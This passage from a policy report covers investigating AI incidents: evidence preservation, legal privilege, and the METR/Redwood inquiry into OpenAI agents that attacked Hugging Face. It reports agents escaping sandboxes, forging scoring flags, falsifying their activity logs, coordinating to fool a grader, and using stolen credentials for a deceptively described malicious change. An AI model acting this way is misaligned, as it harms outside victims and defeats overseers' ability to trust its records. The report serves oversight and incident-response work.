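Companies can partly solve this by sharing what they find. A developer that bans a hacker could send the hacker's network addresses and targets to its competitors the same day, so they could search their own records. Axios reported that Graham asked Congress for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing such information with the government and between companies.

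Most of this sharing is currently voluntary, because most misuse falls below the thresholds in state reporting laws. A company that publishes a case also risks headlines about crimes committed with its model. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing "if we don't incentivize (or require)" it. A duty to share serious cases confidentially would reduce the disadvantage for companies that are open about misuse.

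### What governments add, and what privacy law allows

Governments have sources that companies don't. Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to China partly because the hackers kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays. The choice of targets and technical evidence from the hackers' network also supported this. This is decent evidence, but a careful group could fake its working hours. An intelligence agency may be able to check the evidence against intercepted messages or information from informants. For the Russian campaign, Microsoft relied on the US and UK governments' finding that the wider group, known as Midnight Blizzard, belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

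Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. A court can order a hosting company, a payment processor and several AI developers to produce records about the same suspect, whereas Anthropic can only ask for them. The police can seize servers and make arrests, and a government can sanction another state's hackers, while the most a company can do is ban offenders from its services.

Privacy law limits what developers may hand over without such an order. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily giving the contents of those messages to the government. The act makes exceptions, including for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury, but otherwise the police usually need a warrant. Congress wrote the act long before today's chatbots existed, and how it applies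 to them is less certain than how it applies to email. In Europe, a company needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation to disclose personal data, and a foreign court's order is not enough by itself.

These rules can slow an investigation. A Mexican prosecutor who wanted the hacker's conversations from Anthropic would normally have to request them through the US government under a treaty, which can take months. But they also protect many innocent people. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a hacker's transcripts may contain data stolen from thousands of others. OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the public can't tell how many involved an immediate danger and how many were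 mistakes.

Indicators of an attack raise fewer privacy problems than conversations do, because a malicious file's fingerprint reveals nothing about ordinary customers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection for sharing indicators. At a December 2025 hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar warned that the act would expire the following month and called for a ten-year extension. Lasting protection would let a developer share indicators the day it finds them. The police could then get a warrant for the conversations, which the developer would have to preserve in the meantime.

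## Securing evidence when lawyers run the investigation

A warrant is only useful if the developer still has what the police want. After an AI incident, much of the evidence will disappear within days unless somebody saves it, and the engineers who could do that are busy stopping the agents. The company's lawyers usually arrive soon afterwards and want the evidence kept, but they also influence what the investigators write down and who gets to read it.

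### What to save in the first hours

| Evidence | What it can show | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | An agent's instructions, reasoning and actions | Routine deletion |
| Checkpoints | Whether the same version would do it again, and when in training the behaviour appeared | Deletion to free up storage; loss of the encryption key |
| System logs and machine memory | Which systems the agents reached, whatever the agents themselves wrote about it | Overwriting; restarting or wiping a machine; tampering |
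| Staff messages | Who noticed a warning, and what they made of it | Chats that delete themselves |
| Record of decisions | Who let a run continue or restart, and on what information | Nobody writing it down |

Repairing a hacked system often destroys evidence of what the intruder did, because the quickest way to get an intruder out of a machine is to wipe it and reinstall everything. When the Artifactory server failed in early July, OpenAI's responders copied its storage before they rebuilt it. That copy is presumably how OpenAI later dated the first file that agents wrote there to 20 April, 18 days before the failed attack of 8 May.

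Two weeks later the responders were in more of a hurry. They wiped the machines they knew the agents had taken over and began rebuilding the whole cluster. OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders copied the machines first. They did preserve the files in the agents' account on an outside storage service before removing them. Those files included Hugging Face's credentials, which led OpenAI to the victim. If the responders had deleted the files without saving them, the two companies might not have made the connection that day.

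Evidence also disappears without anyone doing anything wrong. When logs fill up, the system overwrites the oldest entries. Training produces many large checkpoints, and developers have good reason to delete most of them to save storage. To answer METR's question about whether training had strengthened the misbehaviour, an investigator would need checkpoints from May and June, when nobody at OpenAI had reason to think of them as evidence. Staff chats can also be lost. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that, during litigation over its app store, Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which deleted themselves after 24 hours.

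The agents can also tamper with evidence. In July they faked parts of their own activity logs, and an agent with administrator access can delete logs. They also scattered material over public text-sharing sites and other companies' services, and those companies may erase it on their usual schedule without knowing that it's evidence. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance of October asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. One way to do this is to copy every entry immediately to a separate system that the agents can't reach.

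The record of decisions is probably the easiest evidence to lose, because nobody may have written the decisions down. OpenAI has disclosed that on 27 June its on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, but not who made the final decision or what that person knew. A short note from that day could be more useful to a regulator than many transcripts. OpenAI now plans to specify who may decide to pause a system, isolate it, notify affected parties or put it back into service, so investigators should at least know whose notes to ask for.

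An injured party can write to the developer and demand that it preserve all of this. In the United States, a company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and such a letter makes it hard to claim that it didn't expect one. Judges can punish a company for losing electronic evidence, but the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, require a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Hugging Face couldn't have written to the right company before 20 July, almost two months after the warnings of May, because it didn't know who had attacked it.

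### Why the lawyers hire the engineers

US law gives a company two ways to keep an investigation from its opponents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither normally covers an engineer's report to a manager about a hacked server.

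A company can try to extend this protection to the engineer by having a lawyer do the hiring. The company hires an outside law firm, which hires a security company, often under a contract that all three sign. The security company reports to the lawyers, who decide which of the client's employees see the findings. The legal basis is *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant who worked for a tax law firm. The appeals court reasoned that a lawyer may need an accountant to understand a client's complicated story, much as they might need an interpreter, and that the accountant's presence shouldn't end the privilege.

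This arrangement is common. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020 (cited in Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023). OpenAI seems to have used the same arrangement in its response to the July breach, since it names CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel".

### What outsiders can still get

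Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so OpenAI can't make a transcript secret by sending it to a lawyer. A plaintiff could ask an on-call engineer under oath whether they saw the alert of 27 June and what they did about it, and the engineer would have to answer. But the engineer could refuse to repeat what they told the company's lawyers about that day. OpenAI could also try to withhold an expert's memo on why nobody stopped the test.

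This compromise is reasonable in an ordinary data breach, because a plaintiff's own expert can interpret the server logs. It works less well for a frontier model. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research needed AI agents, and computing power that OpenAI paid for, to get through the transcripts. A small company that received the same files in a lawsuit might not be able to afford the analysis needed to understand them.

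A judge can override work-product protection and order a company to hand over factual material if plaintiffs have a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Schwarcz and colleagues think that plaintiffs in data-breach cases will rarely qualify, since they can usually analyse the logs themselves. An AI case could go differently if, for example, experts working for the developer's lawyers reran a prototype a hundred times before the company cut off access to it. Nobody outside could repeat the experiment, which is close to the textbook reason for the exception.

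The plaintiff could also ask the judge for access to the checkpoint, since the federal rules let parties test each other's evidence as well as copy it. The developer would object, with some justification, that the weights are valuable and dangerous.

### How US courts have ruled

Judges have disagreed about whether hiring outside experts through a lawyer is enough to keep their findings from the people suing the company. The companies in the table all wanted this protection after suffering data breaches.

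| Case | Test | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Did the work serve the company's lawyers or its ordinary business? | Target ran two investigations, one for the payment card companies and one for its lawyers | Target kept the lawyers' investigation secret |
| Experian (2017) | Did the company produce the report because it expected litigation, and would the report otherwise have been substantially different? | The experts reported to outside counsel, and Experian's own response team saw only a redacted version | Experian kept the report secret |
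| Capital One (2020) | Was litigation the "driving force", and would essentially the same report have existed without it? | The bank already had a contract with the same experts for almost the same work, and gave the report to dozens of technical staff | The plaintiffs got the report |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Would the firm have ordered substantially the same report in the ordinary course of business? | The firm used the report for business purposes and shared it with its IT staff and the FBI | The plaintiff got the report |
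| Rutter's (2021) | Was identifiable or impending litigation the main motive? | The company only suspected a breach when it hired the experts | The plaintiffs got the report |

The exact test a court uses makes a big difference to whether a report is protected. The judge in Rutter's required litigation to be the main reason for the report, but the judge in Experian didn't ask whether it was. Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, had hired its experts before it knew whether anyone had broken in. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* explains that this counted against its claim to have been preparing for a lawsuit. That rule is awkward for AI incidents, because a company may start investigating before it knows that anyone else has been harmed. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders were looking at odd activity on their own servers and did not know there was an outside victim. A company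 that investigates this early would get less protection than one that waits for a lawyer's letter.

Clark Hill, itself a law firm, and Rutter's both lost their claims to attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. According to Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, the judge in Clark Hill's case found that the firm's "true objective" was to obtain cybersecurity expertise. Alston & Bird (2021) pointed out that the judge reached this result by reading *Kovel* narrowly.

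Companies seem to lose these disputes more often than they win. Greenwald (2025), in *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, discussed twelve cases since 2015, and courts had ordered disclosure in nine. The companies that won had set up two separate workstreams, one to support their lawyers and one to find and repair the breach. But to claim work-product protection, a company has to maintain that it already expected litigation when it ordered the report, which means it also had a duty to preserve evidence from that moment.

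OpenAI would have a mixed case for withholding CrowdStrike's analysis. A federal court in California would apply the same work-product test as in Experian, which favours OpenAI. But OpenAI says publicly that it engaged CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. Judges usually regard that kind of work as ordinary business. In a 2019 case, the judge held it against Dominion Dental, a dental insurer, that it had publicised its experts' work to reassure customers. A judge could well let OpenAI withhold advice about its legal exposure but order it to hand over the rest.

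### What secrecy does to an investigation

Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers responded to rulings like Capital One's by writing less down. They held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They didn't record the calls because participants were uncomfortable with it, but at least two of the three researchers attended each one, and they later sent every participant a summary to check. Interviews like these are a good way to learn why people follow a practice, but they can't establish how common it is.

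If investigators don't write a final report, plaintiffs can't obtain one. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer's clients used to get a written report about three-quarters of the time, but after the Capital One ruling, at least three-quarters went without. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases have a formal report, because in a report "we would have to document all the screw ups".

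Other habits of lawyers damage the investigation itself. Lawyers often prefer a security firm that doesn't know the client's network, because some judges are suspicious of existing contractors. They may insist that questions go through them, and one investigator said that short-lived evidence can vanish in the meantime. They also ask investigators to leave out recommendations, because if an expert lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, failing to make the other six could look like negligence after the next breach. The client's technical staff, who have to prevent that breach, may hear the findings only second-hand.

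Regulators also have trouble getting evidence. One state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence. But many of the lawyers thought cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, wasn't worth it. Frontier developers don't need a licence to train a model, so regulators can't make the same threat to them.

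OpenAI was much more open than this about the July breach. It published a long technical report that included planned improvements, and let METR and Redwood publish their own. The study may also overstate the problem for companies of this size. The lawyers most opposed to written reports handled huge numbers of small breaches for insurers, while a frontier developer would probably hire an expensive firm that decides case by case whether to write one. Still, OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning behind the decision of 27 June, which is what a plaintiff would most want to read. There may be an innocent explanation for this.

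### The case for protection

Lawyers have a serious argument for secrecy. People who investigate a failure need to guess, and early guesses are often wrong. In one case from the study, a chief executive concluded that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the breach had started before anyone hacked that computer. If such guesses could appear in court, employees would stop putting them in writing. A company might also decide that it is safer not to investigate, because an investigation that uncovers a second, worse incident gives plaintiffs a case they wouldn't otherwise have had.

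After Capital One, companies trusted the legal protection less and wrote less down, which supports this argument. But most interviewees in the same study thought that companies carried out security audits before a breach even though these get almost no legal protection, because the benefit of better security outweighs the legal risk. A developer whose agents may still be loose has at least as strong a reason to investigate. Without protection, it would probably still look for the technical cause, but it might be much less willing to ask which of its managers had ignored the warnings.

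### Who might use the evidence

Most data breaches never lead to a lawsuit, so some of the lawyers' caution looks excessive. Frontier developers have more to worry about.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the July breach. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described them as more than 50 pages long and covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing material. The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company promised its customers in that material with the company's records. The agency also plans to make executives testify.

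Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays a CBS News story, reports that the FTC plans to demand information from other AI organisations later, including METR. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't the developer's lawyer, so the government may be able to obtain whatever the developer shows the evaluator. This could help the FTC now, but it gives developers a reason to show evaluators less next time.

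Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September, alleging inadequate safety measures. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Evidence of how OpenAI handles warnings could matter in both cases, though neither is mainly about the July breach. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but probably not for this breach, which state officials think the company had no duty to report.

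A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September, alleging an unfair business practice that threatens the public with serious harm. Companies that lose money in an incident can sue too, as Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike after a faulty update in July 2024.

Selling shares to the public brings further duties. Anthropic filed for a planned stock market listing in October. Investors can sue over a registration statement that omits something important, so concealing a serious incident could lead to a securities case. Once listed, a company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. These rules encourage openness only about incidents that affect the value of the shares, and an agent's first successful escape from a sandbox could be very important for safety without affecting revenue.

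Hoefer observes that a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI, for example, concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Publishing that was honest and useful, but anyone suing the company will quote it.

### Possible remedies

A legal duty to preserve evidence looks like the most urgent reform, and it has few drawbacks. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must keep. The existing duty begins when a company expects a lawsuit, and in May OpenAI had little reason to expect one. A better trigger would be an event, such as an agent getting past a limit on its internet access. The developer would then have to keep the transcripts, the nearest checkpoints and the messages of the staff who dealt with the incident. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a similar process for data breaches, entirely separate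 from the repair work, that would copy logs and disk images for plaintiffs and investigators to use later.

Storing all this costs money, and a collection of dangerous weights and stolen passwords would attract thieves. The developer could keep the files itself and deposit only a digital fingerprint of each one with the government. If anyone altered a file afterwards, its fingerprint would no longer match the deposited one. Fingerprints can't reveal that a company left a file out, so the law would also need penalties for missing files.

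Lawmakers could also limit how plaintiffs use a company's own investigation. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for incident response that a company would have without hiring a lawyer and would keep if it shared its findings with regulators or insurers. In return, the company would have to disclose a standard set of facts. They also suggest extending a federal rule of evidence that stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier negligence. A comparable rule in aviation keeps the official investigators' conclusions about a crash out of damages suits.

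Extending the rule on repairs would do plaintiffs fairly little harm, and a developer could strengthen its sandboxes without worrying that a jury would treat this as an admission of fault. The broader privilege would hurt injured parties more in an AI case than in an ordinary breach, because the developer's analysis may be the only competent one available. Congress shouldn't grant that privilege without giving plaintiffs some way to have an independent expert test the preserved model.

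GovAI wants governments to test a safe harbour for early, candid reports, an idea that has precedents. Kolt and colleagues proposed shielding developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Congress has already done something similar on a small scale with a 2022 law that lets operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks to the Department of Homeland Security without giving up privilege.

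Legal protection for developers that report promptly seems clearly better if it covers only the report, not the incident itself. Regulators couldn't use the report to fine the company, but they could still act on the logs, and victims could still sue. If the protection covered the incident, a developer could cause serious damage, report it promptly and owe nothing. A company should lose even the narrower protection if it destroys evidence or leaves out something it knew.

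A company could split the inquiry in two without a new law. A technical team would work out what happened and how to prevent it, knowing that regulators and plaintiffs will probably read its report. The lawyers would separately examine what the company might owe, and keep their findings secret. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* warns that two tracks in name only will not suffice, and Clark Hill lost its privilege claim despite saying it had run two.

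None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran split investigations, mainly because they thought them expensive and unnecessary. Greenwald's cases suggest that the lawyers may have been too dismissive, and expense is a weak objection from a company that can afford to train frontier models. A harder problem is that the legal and technical teams need to interview the same few engineers. An engineer whom a lawyer has just warned to be careful will also be guarded with the technical team. The technical team should therefore interview the engineers and record their answers before the lawyers get involved, although some engineers may reasonably want lawyers of their own. Few developers would volunteer for this. Target ran a separate factual inquiry because the payment card companies required it, and a regulator would probably have to require the same of AI developers.

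## Finding the cause from outside: what METR and Redwood could and could not do

Even if a developer preserves the evidence and lets outsiders examine it, they still have to find out what caused the incident. METR and Redwood Research tried to do this at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and their investigation is the best test so far of how well it can work. OpenAI cooperated more than most companies probably would, and the three investigators knew about as much about misbehaving AI agents as anyone outside a frontier developer. If they couldn't establish something, a regulator with a subpoena would probably struggle to do so too.

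### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and the investigators originally planned a single two-day visit. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved and their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt began with about 80 transcripts. They asked for broader data, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the final day, a copy of the agents' main message board. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back on 5 August and again on 15 August, for two days each time.

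Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

The investigators had to reassemble the agents' files. The agents had split them into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit them on the message board, so the copy contained about 1.2 million entries. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them, although it did look up 20 as a check.

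The investigators worked around this by finding moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimating the times in between. They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the method's error because the known times tend to cluster. Still, the estimates are accurate enough to put most events in order, which shows that skilled outsiders can fill some gaps in a developer's records.

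### What they found

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents could produce flags without doing the tasks. They spent the following days trying to make these flags look legitimate.

The agents divided this work into large projects. One group tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier versions. Others tried to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it, or tried to falsify the records of their own actions. One agent with a large budget acted as a coordinator, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the result. Many of these agents believed they had already failed, so they had less to lose.

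The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this research. To find out why agents joined it, the investigators had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed interest in the scoring program and 89 in other agents' transcripts or solutions to their own tasks. It judged that the main motive was the scoring program for about 60 and transcripts or solutions for about 30.

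The 60 and the 30 are rough figures. Nearly all the agents mentioned both motives, the investigators say the two were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the classification carefully. A better reason to believe their conclusion is that the agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A stolen answer would have been little use to them unless they also knew what the scoring program would accept.

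### How more data changed the answer

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a natural way to investigate a break-in, but it's likely to miss agents that were working on something else, including the projects that led to the break-in.

The investigators discovered how much was missing by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of these messages concerned the attack, and at first they could trace only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then ran a much simpler search for any agent that had touched the main message board between 7 and 13 July. This produced 1,196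 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

The new transcripts changed their view of what the agents were trying to do. Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that before the third visit they had seen agents name themselves and issue orders to wait or proceed, but couldn't tell whether this had any function or was "play-acting". With nearly all the transcripts, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that finished it. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word all over the board that they had taken for a stage in some plan, was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator.

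Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on the last visit, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, or even after four, the same three people would have given the public a much less accurate explanation, though they would at least have warned readers that the data was incomplete. A less careful team might not have run the check and could easily have published the wrong explanation with confidence.

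OpenAI's researchers were still working out what had happened when they searched for the first transcripts, and they looked for what they already knew about. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose those transcripts to mislead anyone. But outsiders who depend on the developer's search also end up relying on its understanding of the incident.

### What the transcripts couldn't settle

Many people suspected the agents turned to hacking because their task was about hacking. Cotra thinks it mattered more that the tasks were impossible. She points out that, by OpenAI's account, an agent also broke out of its sandbox during a biology task that needed a tool it didn't have.

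This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from one case. The obvious test would be to give the same model impossible tasks from several fields and compare the results. The investigators couldn't do that because OpenAI had deactivated the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Cotra called this a natural reaction to legal and public pressure, but argued that researchers at OpenAI, and ideally outsiders, should be able to test the model under much tighter security. She seems right, because although the model is dangerous to run carelessly, nobody can test a proposed explanation without it.

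Other questions could be answered only with access to OpenAI's systems. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including several that were leading the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget. They don't know what the process was, though OpenAI's job records would presumably show it. The investigators couldn't search the systems themselves, so they could pursue a surprise like this one only if OpenAI's staff had time to help.

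METR and Redwood convincingly established the immediate causes, which were the agents' persistence, the impossible tasks, the long runs and the shared software. The agents also expected a strict scoring program because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. The investigators could not establish why the model responded to this by attacking other companies' computers. That would have required evidence from training, which was outside the agreed scope.

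### Too much to read

The following calculation is an illustration, because OpenAI didn't let the investigators publish the transcripts' exact lengths. Suppose that each transcript contains one million tokens, and that a token is about three-quarters of a word. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need:

1,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, per transcript

At that rate, reading 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or about 31 years of 40-hour weeks for one person and more than ten years for a team of three. Semafor put the text at roughly 10,000 novels, which fits the same assumption. The real figure is probably higher, since the investigators say transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Much of the material is also harder to read than a novel, because the agents wrote to each other in compressed jargon.

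Taking a random sample is the usual answer to having too much to read, but it leaves some uncertainty. As a second illustration, imagine that the investigators had traced 100 random messages and found the author of every one in their transcripts. Some authors could still be missing. If 3% of all messages came from agents outside the dataset, the chance of drawing 100 messages without hitting one of them would be:

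0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a perfect result would rule out a gap much larger than 3% with 95% confidence, but it would not rule out a gap of 3%, which is 2,100 of the 70,000 messages.

The actual result was slightly worse. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages, and for six more they found the agent but not the action. They couldn't trace the last one to any agent. With one miss in 100, the best estimate is that 1% of messages came from missing agents, but by the same reasoning the share could be as high as about 4.7%, or 3,300 messages. They concluded that their dataset included the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity. That is a fair best guess, but the sample only just supports 95% as a minimum.

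A larger sample would be an easy improvement. If all 1,000 messages in a sample were traceable, the possible gap would shrink to about 0.3%. But a sample from the main board can't measure what agents said elsewhere, and these agents also communicated through an outside file service, datasets on Hugging Face and other parts of Artifactory. The investigators' scans suggest that these channels carried a small minority of the traffic. Those messages could still be important, since hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face after a single agent posted a working way to read files on its servers.

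### Using an implicated model as the analyst

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model, for most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, reading 1.3 billion tokens once would take a little over three minutes.

The investigators ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. Sol went through every section of every transcript, listed the passages that seemed relevant, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

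Sol's safeguards initially hindered the investigation, much as the safeguards on rented models had blocked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI gave the investigators a version of Sol without the cybersecurity classifiers, and they describe this access as crucial. Without OpenAI's help, they would have needed another model.

The more serious problem is that Sol had taken part in the incident, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators were therefore asking a model to report on the misconduct of copies of itself, and of a closely related prototype that those copies had helped. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that the researchers themselves warned that relying on Sol could weaken their inquiry.

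They found several errors:

- While preparing an early chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up failed to say clearly that it was malicious and deceptive.
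- A search for attempts to warn humans returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. None of those agents actually sent a warning.
- A search for deception missed the falsified records, one of the most important findings of the whole investigation.

The third error fits a pattern. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable about deception, or too impressed by how well the agents worked together. Sol could have done this without any bad intent, but it could also have lied. The investigators didn't notice any lies, but they aren't confident that they would have. Cotra said that their method was "completely not robust" to a model that tried to hide the most worrying material.

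When Sol reported that something had happened, it cited a passage that a person could read. The evidence for the message board, the stolen credentials and the experiments with falsified records therefore doesn't depend on Sol's honesty, and Hugging Face's own records confirm much of the attack. But nobody could check Sol's reports that something was absent or rare without repeating the search. The investigators' most reassuring conclusion, that agents seldom tried to deceive humans, relies on such reports. It may well be true, and they say it matched what OpenAI's researchers had seen, but it deserves less confidence than the other findings.

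Investigators could reduce the problem by using a model from a different family. Sending the transcripts to one of OpenAI's competitors would be awkward, but an open-weight model could run on the developer's premises, so no data would have to leave. It might miss more, because the best open-weight models are some months behind. Investigators could also plant known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the analyst reports. If it reported 18 out of 20, they would know roughly how much to trust it when it reports nothing. Neither method would guarantee honesty, since a capable model might recognise a planted example, but both would cost little compared with $400,000 of computing.

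AI analysis also made the investigators' time the bottleneck again. Sol and its sub-agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always make the most important findings prominent. For three of the twelve searches, including one for sophisticated attempts to evade security checks, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis. Adding investigators might have helped more than adding computing power.

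### Records that the agents had altered

Agents had found a way to make the record show one action while they carried out another, and they falsified entries this way in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They were trying to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. The false entries could also have misled the investigators, who were reading the same transcripts.

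Every falsified entry they found was a small and obvious test. The recorded result didn't match the recorded action, and the agents often discussed the test in their unaltered chains of thought. That made the chain of thought the best evidence that other parts of the transcript were false. The true share is probably above 7%, because Wijk and colleagues know of several cases that Sol's search missed.

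The investigators couldn't rule out subtler falsification. A perfect forgery would leave nothing to find, but they argue that agents would probably have made some half-successful attempts first, and the investigators saw none. This argument is good for the period they studied but weaker for the message board, which OpenAI copied on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it. The investigators think agents probably didn't change the board, partly because the agents had little reason to.

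Most of the transcripts were also missing a little activity. Some appeared to end early, and sometimes an agent's environment restarted and erased the latest part of its record. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. That is enough to understand a project involving hundreds of agents, but the missing part could include a decisive action by one of them.

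### The access a diagnosis needs

Investigators who want to find the cause of an incident on this scale need:

1. A complete set of transcripts, or the ability to search for them. The developer should disclose the exact search terms behind any selection, so that investigators can test what it leaves out.
2. Exact times for the agents' actions, and the records of when each run started, stopped and restarted.
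3. A second record that the agents couldn't reach, such as network logs kept on a separate system. Investigators could compare it with the transcripts to find falsified entries.
4. The same version of the model, in a secure environment that reproduces the original test. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions or the subject of an impossible task.
5. Evidence from training, including earlier checkpoints, the tasks and the scoring rules. They would need this to answer METR's questions about where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the underlying causes.
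6. The people who trained the model and the people who responded to the alarms, with enough time for follow-up questions.
7. A capable analyst model that played no part in the incident, without safeguards that block the work, and enough computing power to run it repeatedly.
8. Several weeks, and more than three people. OpenAI's investigators needed three visits just to get nearly complete data, and they obtained their best evidence in the last two days.

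## What government AI institutes can investigate for themselves

METR and Redwood Research could examine the July breach because OpenAI invited them. A government that didn't want to wait for an invitation would probably turn to its own experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US centre CAISI or the EU AI Office. Of these, only the AI Office has the power to make a developer cooperate, and it has few staff to use that power.

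### Staff, money and clearances

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks the best equipped of the three. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to Britain's public supercomputers. Besides testing models, it advises the British government and has more than £15 million for research grants. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, his appointment will probably strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence services. One AISI job advertisement requires security clearance. Cleared staff would be useful in a case like the Russian campaign of 2026, because the intelligence services may know things about the hackers that no company does.

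CAISI is much smaller. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research last year, of which $10 million went to CAISI, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts money from elsewhere, and considers even that too little for CAISI's assigned work. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Commerce Department chose CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations in 2025, so an investigation involving classified information would probably also need the National Security Agency.

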